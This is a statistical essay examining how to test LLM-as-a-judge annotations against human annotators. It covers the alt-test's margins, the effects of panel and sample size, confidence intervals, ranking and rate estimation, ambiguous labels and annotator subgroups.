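*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of what individual neurons in language models do, used Gemini-3-Flash to choose between pairs of descriptions. It tested the judge against three graduate students on 50 items with a margin of 0.15, and the judge won against all three. The judge's average advantage probability was 0.897 and the students' was 0.885, so judge and student tied on about 78% of items and the judge was ahead by about one item in a hundred. If each student's results had matched these averages exactly, the judge would have beaten all three at a margin of 0.15 (p ≈ 0.009)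 but none at 0.10 (p ≈ 0.05).

### The sweep and the simulations

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on their ten datasets with a range of margins, using four of their 2024 models. With margins below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset except CEBaB-S, a set of star ratings for restaurant reviews. With margins above 0.3, every model passed on every dataset, except for SummEval and one model's results on the tangram descriptions. They concluded that the useful range is 0.05 to 0.3, which includes all three values in their rule of thumb.

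Calderon and colleagues also ran simulations with four possible labels, one noise level for the humans and another for the LLM, a setup that Omar and colleagues later adapted. For each combination of settings, Calderon and colleagues made 2,500 draws, each with three of the humans and between 30 and 200 items.

When the LLM was exactly as noisy as the humans, it passed at a margin of 0.2 with fewer than 50 items, but it didn't pass at margins below 0.1. To pass at a margin of zero, its noise level had to be more than 0.3 below theirs.

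An LLM that only matches people should fail at a margin of zero, because it doesn't outperform them. At small positive margins, it fails only because there are too few items.

The margin therefore sets how far below an annotator a researcher will let the LLM fall, and also compensates for the imprecision of a small sample. As a result, the same margin can be strict in a pilot study and generous in a large one. Suppose 60% of items are ties and the margin is 0.2. On 50 items, the LLM would normally have to at least match an annotator to win, but on several thousand it could win while trailing by 18 items in every 100.

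### Is the rule of thumb any good?

The range comes from a sweep that shows which margins separated the models of 2024 into passes and failures. This is useful because a test that every model passes is uninformative, but one weakness is that the sweep doesn't measure how much loss a project can tolerate. The same sweep on much better models would probably give a lower range, even though a bad label would do just as much harm.

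A second weakness is more serious: the rule gives the LLM the most leeway against the best annotators.

When there is an answer key, the net shortfall is the LLM's error rate minus the annotator's. Against an expert who gets 5% of items wrong, a margin of 0.2 lets an LLM get almost 25% wrong, nearly five times as many. Against a crowd worker who gets 30% wrong, a margin of 0.1 lets it get almost 40% wrong, nearly a third more.

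The obvious reply is that expert labour costs more, but the saving is only half of the calculation. Let s be the money saved per label, and h the harm done by a label that is worse than the annotator's would have been. If a better label does as much good as a worse one does harm, replacing the annotator pays as long as the net shortfall is below

ε = s / h

If replacing a crowd worker's label with an LLM's saves $0.10 and a bad label costs $1, the margin is 0.10. If replacing an expert's label saves $5 and a bad label costs $100, the margin is 0.05. Projects often hire experts because mistakes are expensive, and in those cases the margin may need to be smaller for experts than for crowd workers.

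Calderon and colleagues allow for this, writing that "any value can be valid" if the researcher justifies it reasonably, for example by the consequences of mistakes or the importance of the labels to the study. Their rule of thumb is only a default, but researchers tend to keep defaults. Both *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* and *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* chose 0.15 as suitable for skilled annotators.

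Their other reply is that unreliable annotators call for a smaller margin, of 0.1 or less. This makes sense, because people who label carelessly are an easy standard to meet and an LLM shouldn't get a further allowance on top. It also removes some of the temptation to recruit weak annotators so that the LLM will pass. (Omar and colleagues went the other way in AltRA-Test, whose margin grows as the humans disagree more.)

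However, whether annotators are experts or crowd workers is a poor guide to their reliability. The crowd workers who judged sentiment in restaurant reviews had a Fleiss's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.74, while the experts who compared chatbot conversations on MT-Bench had 0.49. Under the rule, the margin was 0.1 for the crowd workers' dataset and 0.2 for the experts'. Harder tasks produce more disagreement, so the experts weren't necessarily less careful. But a researcher who followed the advice about low agreement would have chosen a smaller margin for MT-Bench than one who followed the advice about experts.

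### How drug regulators treat the margin

Medical regulators have argued about margins for decades, because a company that sets a wide enough one can make a poor drug look acceptable. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) tells companies to specify the margin in advance and limits its size. The largest possible margin, M1, is the entire benefit of the existing drug over a placebo, as estimated from earlier trials. Companies normally have to meet a smaller margin, M2, so that the new drug keeps an adequate part of that benefit.

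The alt-test has no such ceiling but would benefit from one. The closest equivalent of a placebo is a judge that ignores the items. Suppose three annotators agree that 88 of 100 reviews are positive and 12 are negative. A judge that calls every review positive ties with each annotator on 88 reviews and loses on 12, so the annotators' entire advantage over it is 0.12. At a margin of 0.2, this judge would win against all three (p ≈ 0.008 each). With more items, it would also win at 0.15.

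Before testing a real LLM, researchers can check for this by calculating how far a judge that always gives the most common label would score below each annotator. Any margin near that figure is too wide. In this example, requiring the LLM to keep at least 60% of the annotators' advantage over that judge would mean a margin of about 0.05.

The European Medicines Agency is stricter about reasons. A draft, EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after the fact, because it is hard to show that the data didn't influence the choice. When a company wants to show that its drug is nearly as good as an existing one, the margin has to rest on a clinical judgment about what loss patients can accept. Several of its other points bear directly on the alt-test:

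- If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant loss, the company should admit it, not pick an arbitrary margin that the trial can achieve. A range of margins based on where models begin to pass is open to a similar complaint.
- A large benefit from the existing drug doesn't make a large loss acceptable. The same reasoning counts against giving an LLM more leeway because the annotators are very good.
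- Expected advantages elsewhere, such as convenience, can't justify a wider margin when the company plans the trial. Regulators weigh them later, alongside the measured loss.

The last point conflicts with treating ε as an allowance for cost, but it doesn't fully apply to annotation. A new drug's advantages may be uncertain before the trial, whereas a researcher knows roughly what an expert and an LLM cost. A regulator also decides on behalf of every future patient, while a researcher who wants rough labels for an exploratory study may have little to lose. Still, it makes sense to measure the loss first and then ask whether the savings are worth it.

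### Fixing the margin beforehand

The simplest remedy is to write down the margin, and the reason for it, before comparing the LLM's labels with the human ones. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) describes an extreme case in which a researcher computes the confidence interval and then sets the margin just outside it. The test then always succeeds, whatever the truth, so its 5% error rate no longer holds. In their simulations, the error rate rose with the correlation between the margin and the data.

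Setting a margin doesn't ensure that it is a good one. Campbell and Gustafson describe two trials of ximelagatran, a proposed replacement for the blood thinner warfarin. Both trials used a margin of two percentage points for the rate of strokes and other clots, and the drug met it each time. An FDA advisory committee later judged the margin too generous. The FDA refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because the drug might damage the liver.

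They also describe a case that supports rules of thumb. The makers of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, failed to show that it was superior to another treatment and had set no margin for non-inferiority. The FDA's reviewer accepted non-inferiority anyway, because the result was inside the standard margin for insulins. A shared convention is hard for any one company to adjust in its own favour. The margins of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 are also hard to adjust in this way, as long as it is clear which kind of annotator a study used.

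### Reporting more than one margin

Another remedy is to report ω as a curve over margins. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the curve is 0 up to a margin of 0.008, 1/3 up to 0.135, 2/3 up to 0.222 and 1 beyond that. Readers who think 0.15 is too generous can see that the LLM would fail at 0.10.

The curve can also be summarized by the smallest margin at which the judge passes, which is 0.135 here. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, make the general case for reporting such a figure instead of a verdict. They argue that researchers can rarely justify one fixed margin objectively, and that few practical decisions depend on whether an effect falls just above or just below it. For a single comparison, the smallest margin the data support is an upper confidence limit on the true shortfall. A decision-maker can convert it into a limit on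 what they stand to lose.

Critics object that a test at the smallest supported margin always succeeds, because the margin is defined that way. Campbell and Gustafson also relay an argument by the statistician Ng that a second identical study would confirm a result at that margin only about half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that the limit has its own guarantee, which is no less formal than a test's error rate and more useful for decisions.

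When the margin comes from the data, it is sound to report that the judge trails this annotator by at most so many items in a hundred, because this doesn't claim that the loss is acceptable. "The judge passes at a margin of 0.135" is a poor headline because it presents that margin as a standard the judge had to meet.

With several annotators there is a further complication. The alt-test's control of false discoveries applies to a margin chosen in advance, not to whichever point on the curve a reader picks out later. A simple fix is to give each of the three annotators a one-sided confidence limit at an error rate of 5%/3, so that all three limits hold together with at least 95% confidence:

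| Annotator | Observed net shortfall of the LLM | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.14 |
| Cara | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Readers can apply any margin they like, even after seeing the results, by counting the limits below it. One limit is below 0.10, two are below 0.15 and three are below 0.25. Ben's limit means that if the LLM replaced him in a project with 10,000 items, labels worse than his would outnumber better ones by at most about 1,400.

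A fixed margin is still needed for a yes-or-no decision made by a rule that others can check. A paper can state the margin its authors chose beforehand and also print the limits next to the verdict. The limits include sampling error, so they will be wide for any judge tested on only a few items, even a good one.

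## What few annotators and few items do to the winning rate

With m annotators, the winning rate ω can take only m + 1 values. For three annotators, the minimum that Calderon and colleagues recommend, these are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One borderline p-value can therefore change an LLM's winning rate by 33 percentage points, and a change from 1/3 to 2/3 turns a fail into a pass.

### Odd and even panels

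The pass mark of 0.5 is stricter for panels with an odd number of annotators, because an LLM can't beat exactly half of them. It has to beat two of three annotators (67%) or three of five (60%), but only two of four or three of six (50%). All five of the original passes at exactly 0.5 came from panels of four, eight or ten.

A project can therefore make the test easier to pass by adding a fourth annotator. Suppose an LLM performs exactly as well as every annotator, on 100 items with 60 ties per comparison and a margin of 0.15. If the tests were independent, the LLM would pass about two-thirds of the time with three annotators and about three-quarters of the time with four.

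The correction for multiple tests gets stricter as the panel grows, which reduces the difference. An LLM that wins against exactly two of three annotators needs p-values of 0.0182 or less for both. The limit is 0.012 for two of four annotators and 0.0085 for seven of 13.

With four annotators, requiring more than half would be harsh, because the LLM would need three wins (75%). Recruiting an odd number of annotators is a simpler fix.

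### What three people reveal about other annotators

Researchers usually want to know how an LLM compares with the people they might hire, not only with the three who took part. Suppose the three were drawn independently from a large pool, and the LLM matches a share p of that pool. The chance that it matches all three is p³, which is about 5% when p is 0.37. So even if the LLM matches all three, a researcher can say with 95% confidence only that it matches at least 37% of the pool.

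The same calculation for other panels gives these lower bounds:

| Annotators | Wins needed to pass | Lower bound after just passing | Lower bound after winning against all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 14% | 37% |
| 4 | 2 | 10% | 47% |
| 5 | 3 | 19% | 55% |
| 6 | 3 | 15% | 61% |
| 13 | 7 | 29% | 79% |

Even with no losses, an LLM needs at least five wins before the bound rises above 50%. On 10K Prompts, the dataset about prompt quality, GPT-4o-mini won against 12 of 13 annotators, which gives a bound of 68%.

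These bounds are rough. They assume that every win is real and every missed win is a real failure, although weak tests miss many real wins. They also assume that the annotators' results are independent, but the annotators label the same items and serve in each other's reference groups. Three students from one lab may also resemble each other more than three people drawn at random from everyone who could do the job.

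Small panels are common. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, the judge won against all three graduate students on both sets of questions. Because the second set used the same three students, the six wins cover more questions but provide no evidence about how the judge would compare with other annotators.

### A small reference group hides differences

Holding out one of three annotators leaves only two as the reference group, and two people often disagree. This makes the LLM and the held-out annotator look more alike than they are.

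Suppose there are two possible labels, each annotator is right on 80% of items, the LLM is right on 60%, and all their errors are independent. The LLM's true shortfall is 20 items in 100. But the two reference annotators are both right on only 64% of items. They are both wrong on 4% and split on the other 32%, and every split produces a tie between the LLM and the held-out annotator. The shortfall in the test is therefore

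20 × (0.64 − 0.04) = 12 items in 100

With a margin of 0.15 and a few thousand items, this LLM would normally win against all three annotators. With 13 annotators, the other 12 would nearly always have the right majority, so the measured shortfall would be 19.5 items in 100 and the LLM would fail.

The average advantage probability ρ also depends on panel size, because splits among annotators produce ties and ties earn full credit. The same LLM would have a ρ of 0.79 with three annotators and 0.69 with 13. Researchers should be careful about comparing ρ between studies with different panel sizes.

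A better LLM loses some of its lead in the same way. If it were right on 90% of items, its true lead of 10 items in 100 would shrink to 6 with three annotators, so it would need more items to win. Likewise, when Calderon and colleagues ran simulations that kept the gap in noise between the LLM and the humans constant, the LLM needed more items to pass as both became noisier.

Omar and colleagues found a milder version of this in simulations of AltRA-Test, which doesn't need the same annotators to label every item. With 200 items, raising the number of human labels per item from three to 12 raised the pass rate from 96% to 99% for better LLMs and lowered it from 2% to 1% for worse LLMs. The effect was larger with 100 items.

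### The same LLM with more items

In the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, each annotator labelled 100 items and the LLM won against two of them. Here is what happens with more or fewer items if the proportions of wins, ties and losses stay the same and the margin is still 0.15:

| Items | p-value, Ana | p-value, Ben | p-value, Cara | ω | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
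| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.21 | 2/3 | 0.80 |
| 800 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.80 |

The LLM fails with 40 items, passes with 100 and has a perfect score with 800, although it performs equally well in all three cases. Even when it wins against Cara, it trails her by ten items in 100. The extra items only provide stronger evidence that the shortfall is less than 15 in 100.

With enough items, ω settles at the share of annotators whom the LLM beats, matches or trails by less than the margin. With fewer items, ω depends on both the LLM's quality and the sample size, and a reader can't separate the two without the individual results. A winning rate of 1/3 therefore means something very different with 40 items than with 800.

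### How many items a win takes

A researcher can estimate in advance how many items each annotator should label. Let δ be the LLM's true net shortfall against an annotator (negative if the LLM is ahead) and u the share of items that are not ties. If δ is smaller than the margin ε, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² × (u − δ²) / (ε − δ)²

Here z₁ depends on the p-value the LLM has to reach, and z₂ on how likely the researcher wants a win to be. For a p-value of 0.0182, the middle threshold with three annotators, z₁ is 2.09. For an 80% chance of a win, z₂ is 0.84. With 60% ties, the formula gives these numbers of items:

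| True position of the LLM | Margin 0.20 | Margin 0.15 | Margin 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 10 items in 100 | 37 | 54 | 84 |
| Level | 86 | 153 | 344 |
| Behind by 5 items in 100 | 152 | 342 | 1,369 |

When the LLM and the annotator are equally good, δ is zero and the denominator is ε², so halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, from 86 to 344 in the table. Ruling out a shortfall half as large requires half the standard error, and the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

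Halving the margin increases the number of items needed by a smaller factor if the LLM is ahead, because its lead is added to the margin. The number slightly more than doubles for an LLM that leads by 10 items in 100 and rises ninefold for one that trails by 5.

Ties reduce the number of items needed. With a margin of 0.15, an LLM that performs as well as the annotators needs about 77 items if 80% are ties, but about 380 if there are no ties, which is typical with free text.

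### The recommended numbers

The minimum is 30 items per annotator, but Calderon and colleagues say that 50 to 100 are enough in most cases. They base this on tests of the best of their 2024 models on each dataset, drawing three annotators and varying numbers of items. With a margin of 0.2, the model usually began to pass before 100 items, and before 50 on half of the datasets. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items, but it never passed on MT-Bench, SummEval or LGBTeen.

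Halving the margin roughly doubled the number of items, rather than quadrupling it. The formula gives a doubling for an LLM that leads the annotators by about 14 items in 100, so the best models were probably often well ahead.

The recommendation of 50 to 100 items is therefore too optimistic for an LLM that only matches the annotators. Calderon and colleagues plotted the average ω over many draws, and an average of 0.5 can mean that the LLM fails in about half of them. With a margin of 0.15 and 60% ties, about 150 items is safer for such an LLM. They also suggest that researchers run their own simulations using the expected number of categories and level of human agreement, which is better than relying on any general rule.

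When annotators have little time, researchers may divide the items among more people. Calderon and colleagues describe a way to use such data. If three people labelled one set of 20 items and three others labelled a different set of 20, the researcher can merge the labels of one person from each group into a "combined annotator" with 40 items, then average ω over several ways of pairing the annotators. They warn that this can add variance and make the LLM fail, and say that labelling more items is better. Because a combined annotator merges two people's labels, a win against it doesn't establish that the LLM matches either person.

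### The resampling study

Calderon and colleagues also measured how much smaller samples change the results. For five datasets, they drew three annotators and 100 items at random, computed ω and ρ, and repeated this 100 times. These are some of the averages next to the results on the full data:

| Dataset and model | ω, full data | ω, small samples | ρ, full data | ρ, small samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
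| 10K Prompts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10K Prompts, GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| LGBTeen, GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| LGBTeen, GPT-4o-mini | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Word relations, GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-4o | 0 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

From the full data to the small samples, GPT-4o-mini's ω on 10K Prompts fell by almost half, while its ρ fell by only 0.04. On LGBTeen, its ω fell from 0.75 to 0.10 even though its ρ rose slightly. Across the four models and five datasets, six model-dataset pairings passed on the full data, but only one had an average ω of at least 0.5 in the small samples.

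Chance sometimes raised a model's winning rate. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o won against none of the annotators on the full data, but it won against at least one in some of the small samples.

With an average ω of 0.48, GPT-4o-mini could have passed in anywhere from 22% to 72% of draws, because each draw gave 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and many combinations of these values average 0.48.

The study also changed the number of annotators and the number of items together, so it can't separate their effects. The small samples came from at most 300 items per dataset, so some of the change in ρ may come from using different items. Still, the formula predicts this pattern. A typical researcher, with three annotators and 100 items, will often see an ω far below what a larger study would give the same model.

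### Many annotators with ten items each

*STATe-of-Thoughts* had the opposite problem, with many annotators but very few items for each. It used GPT-5-mini to judge which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. To check the judge, 288 annotators each compared ten pairs of arguments from a pool of 50.

Suppose the judge did better than one annotator on four pairs, tied on five and did worse on one. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.05. But for the judge to win against exactly half of the 288 annotators, the p-value for each of those 144 would have to be about 0.004 or less, because the correction covers 288 tests. The researchers reported the advantage probability, 0.841, instead of ω.

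That was a sensible choice, but the advantage probability of 0.841 makes the judge's lead look larger than it was. The judge agreed with the majority on 72% of pairs, and on average 65% of people did. Together, these figures imply that the judge did better than the held-out person in roughly 23% of comparisons, tied in 61% and did worse in 16%, a net lead of about seven items in 100. The human labels were also a weak standard, since two people chose the same argument only 56% of the time and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118.

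### What an interval for ρ should include

A small sample makes ρ noisier, so researchers should report an interval that reflects how much ρ might change with different items and different annotators.

In the persuasion study, ignoring the variation between items would make the interval too narrow. The study's 288 people made 2,880 comparisons, and treating these as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.85. But there were only 50 pairs of arguments, and the judge disagreed with the majority on 14 of them. Another 50 pairs might easily have produced 10 or 18 disagreements. Allowing for this widens the interval to roughly 0.77 to 0.91.

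The LLM's advantage probabilities against the three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cara, are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. With 800 items each, uncertainty about the items would add only 0.02 or 0.03 on either side of the average. But if the three are a sample from a larger pool, a standard t-interval for the mean of the three values runs from about 0.68 to 0.92. Labelling more items would barely narrow it, because it mostly reflects how much annotators differ. This interval is only a rough guide, since the three values aren't independent, but an interval based on items alone would be far too narrow for a claim about annotators in general.

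In their analysis of the number of items, Calderon and colleagues draw different sets of three annotators as well as different items, and report the range that contains 90% of the resulting values of ρ. This range reflects both sources of uncertainty when the full panel is large. SummEval and MT-Bench have only three annotators, so only one set is possible and the range reflects the items alone.

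An ordinary bootstrap of three annotators draws them with replacement, so at least one person appears twice in 78% of draws. When the procedure holds out one copy of that person, another copy stays in the reference group and always agrees with the first, which makes the LLM look worse. Researchers can avoid this by first comparing each annotator with the other two and then resampling the results. With only three annotators, the resulting interval still tends to be too narrow, so a paper should also report the three advantage probabilities.

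To compare two judges, researchers should compute an interval for the difference between the judges' ρ values, using the same items and annotators for both in every draw. An annotator who is hard to match will often lower both judges' scores, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. A small panel can therefore support a comparison between the judges even when it is too small to establish how either compares with people in general.

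## What a measure must capture for different uses

The winning rate ω, the average advantage probability ρ and the agreement of a mixed panel all depend on how close an LLM's labels are to people's labels on individual items. But projects usually need the labels for something else, such as ranking AI systems or estimating how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, and errors that are harmless for one of these uses can make the labels useless for another.

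### Ranking AI systems

Suppose 60% of chatbot X's answers are good and 50% of chatbot Y's are. Judge A mislabels a random 20% of all answers. Judge B labels X's answers perfectly but mislabels 16% of Y's answers, always by calling bad answers good. Three annotators each independently mislabel 10% of answers.

| Judge | Errors overall | Score for X | Score for Y | ρ | Change in the panel's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
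| A | 20% | 56% | 50% | 0.85 | −0.11 |
| B | 8% | 60% | 66% | 0.94 | +0.02 |

With a margin of 0.05 and enough items, ω would be 0 for A and 1 for B. B does better on all three measures, yet only A ranks the chatbots correctly. A's random errors pull both scores towards 50% without changing their order.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni et al., 2024) looked for this kind of favouritism in 48 judges. Forty were made by giving ten LLMs four different prompts each, and the other eight were reward models, which are trained to score answers. Each judge scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 instructions. The resulting rankings of the systems were compared with the one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The best judge's ranking had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.83 with the human one.

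They defined a judge's bias towards a system s as

bias(s) = average over opponents t of (judge's win rate for s against t − human win rate for s against t)

A system's win rate here is the share of its untied comparisons that it wins. Bias does not affect the ranking if it is the same for every system, so Gera and colleagues measured how much it varied across systems. Judges with more variable bias tended to rank systems less accurately (r = −0.56).

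Before making that comparison, they allowed for a different kind of error, in which a judge exaggerates every gap between systems. Where people prefer one system about 80% of the time, for example, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This makes the win rates wrong but doesn't change the order of the systems, and the judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems better (r = 0.55). Qwen2.5-72B with numerical scores and Llama-3.1-70B with verbal ratings exaggerated about equally, but Llama's bias varied 50% more, and its τ was 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Qwen.

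These models date from 2024, but newer judges also differ widely. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems, which form 36 pairs. Two judges put two pairs each in the wrong order, two got six each wrong, and one got 15 wrong. The cheaper models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with the human votes more than the larger Opus and Sonnet did. A majority vote of all five judges got four pairs wrong, which was worse than the two best judges.

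Voting can't remove a bias that the judges share. In Gera and colleagues' study, most judges overrated the model Athene-70B and often ranked it first. People ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank among the judges was 38th.

If a judge labels answers only as good or bad, is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system, it will rank the systems correctly given enough answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) found that having the same error rates for every system no longer guarantees a correct ranking when there are three or more levels. For example, suppose all of system X's answers deserve 1 point out of 2, while 55% of system Y's deserve 2 and 45% deserve 0. Y is better, with an average of 1.1 to X's 1. A judge whose only mistake is to give 2 points to half of the answers that deserve 1 will score X at 1.5 and Y at 1.1, incorrectly ranking X higher.

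None of the three measures is enough to show whether a judge can rank systems reliably. Researchers could compute them separately for each system's answers, which would expose a judge that does much worse on one system, but not whether its scores were too high or too low. A paper should therefore report the judge's average error for each system, with the sign kept, and the correlation between the judge's ranking and a human one, with an interval. The sign matters because it shows which answers a judge favours. In the law exam study, for example, Gemini-3.1-Pro was more generous to solutions written by LLMs than to those written by people, which would have given the LLM solutions an advantage of about 11 points in a comparison between the two.

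### Estimating a rate

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers are harmful. Let θ be the true share, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The judge will flag a share

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

of all answers. Solving for θ gives the correction

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978, and estimates s and f from a sample that people have also labelled. In one of its examples, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that. It also understates differences, so an improvement from 50% to 90% appears as one from 60% to 84%.

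The measures of agreement can favour the wrong judge for this job. Let 10% of answers be harmful, and compare two judges with annotators who each mislabel 5% of answers:

| Judge | s | f | Errors overall | Uncorrected estimate | ρ | Mixed-panel α | Variance after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | 18% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| D | 40% | 2% | 7.8% | 5.8% | 0.93 | 0.44 | 3.2 |

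The last column assumes that the judge labels an unlimited number of answers. A value of 1 is the variance the company would get by estimating the rate from the same number of human labels alone.

D has a higher ρ and makes fewer errors, so it would also win more easily against the annotators. But once the company corrects for the errors, C's estimate has half the variance of D's, because C separates harmful answers from safe ones much better. Mixed-panel agreement favours C here because it corrects for chance, but it doesn't give s or f, which are needed to correct the estimate of 18%.

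The table also shows that the company would do better without an LLM. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where the two kinds are equally common. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, although Claude-Opus-4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

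That comparison uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, which ignores some of their information about θ. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate θ, s and f together from all the labels and restrict s and f to plausible ranges. For example, if the judge flagged 18 of the 20 answers that people called harmful, s would have to lie between about 0.78 and 0.94. The restriction can introduce a small bias, but it makes the estimate vary less when there are few human labels. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. A version that allowed s and f to vary with the judge's confidence had an error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative.

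Researchers also need s and f to use the judge on a new chatbot. A common shortcut is to subtract the average gap between the judge's labels and the human ones from later estimates. For judge C the gap is 8 points. If 40% of a new chatbot's answers are harmful, C will flag 42%, and the shortcut will give 34%. The formula gives 40%, as long as s and f haven't changed. They may well change if the new chatbot's harmful answers are subtler, so it is worth having people label some of its answers too.

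A paper that reports a rate should therefore also give s, f, the number of human labels used to estimate each, and a confidence interval for the rate that includes the uncertainty in both s and f. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### When several labels are defensible

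The correction treats the human label as the truth, and Lee and colleagues assume that any disagreement between people has been settled. Sometimes it can't be settled, because more than one label is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-judge systems under rating indeterminacy*.

Suppose annotators must label each of 100 replies "rude" or "not rude". Sixty are clear cases. The other 40 are blunt, and either label is defensible, but the form allows only one, and all the annotators happen to choose "not rude" when in doubt. Judge G gets all the clear cases right and labels the blunt replies "rude". Judge H labels the blunt replies "not rude" and gets six of the clear cases wrong.

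G has a ρ of 0.60 and H has 0.94. At a margin of 0.15, H wins against every annotator and G against none. H also preserves the panel's agreement much better. Yet which judge is better depends on what the project wants to do with the blunt replies:

| Rule for the blunt replies | G's errors | H's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Count only replies that are clearly rude | 40 | 6 |
| Count any reply that someone could reasonably find rude | 0 | 46 |
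| Accept either answer | 0 | 6 |

A form that allows only one answer per reply imposes the first rule, even if nobody chose it. A company that wants to remove anything its customers might find rude needs the second rule, but any of the three measures would lead it to pick the wrong judge.

Single labels don't show which replies were open to both answers, so no calculation on them can fix this. Researchers have to ask annotators to tick every label they consider defensible, at least on a sample. They can then keep using ω and ρ with a different alignment score. Under the third rule, the score could be the share of the remaining annotators who ticked the label that the LLM or the held-out annotator gave. G would then tie with everyone on all 100 replies, and H would lose on six. A mixed panel would need a version of α that compares sets of labels, and the LLM would also have to tick every defensible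 label.

When many people have labelled each item, the way they divide may be the useful information. ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, has 100 human labels per item. When Omar and colleagues applied AltRA-Test, their mixed-panel test, to this dataset, adding an LLM to the panel raised α from 0.28 to as much as 0.33. But if 60 people choose one label and 40 choose another, an LLM can raise agreement by always choosing the majority label, and a project that wants to know how people divide would lose the other 40 labels. Such a project should get a distribution of labels from the LLM and compare it with the human one. Omar and colleagues leave an extension of this kind to future work.

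### Representing groups of annotators

Disagreement can also divide annotators by group. Suppose seven of ten annotators share one view of what is offensive, the other three share another, and the two views conflict on 40 of 100 posts. Suppose also that an LLM always sides with the seven.

When the alt-test holds out one of the seven, the LLM ties with that person on every post. When it holds out one of the three, the reference group has seven people from the majority and two from the minority. The LLM matches seven of the nine on each disputed post and the held-out person matches two, so the LLM wins on all 40 disputed posts. The LLM gets a perfect ρ, and its largest wins are against the people whose view its labels leave out. Replacing a random annotator with the LLM also increases agreement within a mixed panel.

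If researchers run the alt-test on those three annotators alone, the result reverses and the winning rate ω is 0. Each held-out person agrees with the other two on all 40 posts, and the LLM agrees with neither of them.

Omar and colleagues ran this kind of group-wise check with AltRA-Test on DICES-350, the chatbot-safety dataset. They divided the annotators by age, education, gender and race into 13 groups, so each person belongs to several. Using each model's best prompt, four LLMs passed with all of the annotators pooled:

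| LLM | ω, all annotators | Groups failed, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.89 | 1 (Latinx) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.88 | 1 (Latinx) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.87 | 3 (including Latinx) |

The high winning rates don't rule out a serious problem with one group. An ω of 0.89 means Gemini-3.1-Pro didn't beat 13 or 14 of the 123 annotators, and all of them could be among the 22 Latinx annotators. A breakdown by group would reveal this, though the reference for each group should also include only members of that group.

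Omar and colleagues conclude that the pooled test hid a misalignment with one group. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because all of the failures were narrow. An LLM with a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would pass in all of them only about half the time. The chance of passing in all of them is probably higher here because the groups overlap, but some failures may still be due to bad luck.

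The test was also harder to pass in the Latinx group than in the others, because its members agreed with each other most, with an α of 0.25. A judge that labelled at random would lower α by about 0.17 in this group, far more than the margin of 0.075. Among the white annotators α was 0.14, so the same judge would lower it by about 0.09, roughly the size of the margin. Eight of the 13 groups had an α below 0.2, the minimum that Omar and colleagues recommend. The LLMs may therefore have represented some of the other groups just as badly without failing the test.

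Researchers who want to represent groups should decide beforehand which ones matter and recruit enough people from each. They should report each group's result with its size, its internal agreement and an interval for the change the LLM makes. The intervals would show whether an LLM does worse for one group or the test was more sensitive there.

If nobody recorded who the annotators were, a team can still check that the LLM doesn't make the panel agree too much. The equivalence version of Omar and colleagues' test does this, but it can't show whose views are missing, and it needs a lot of data. In simulations, an LLM exactly as noisy as the human annotators passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

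### The case for one common measure

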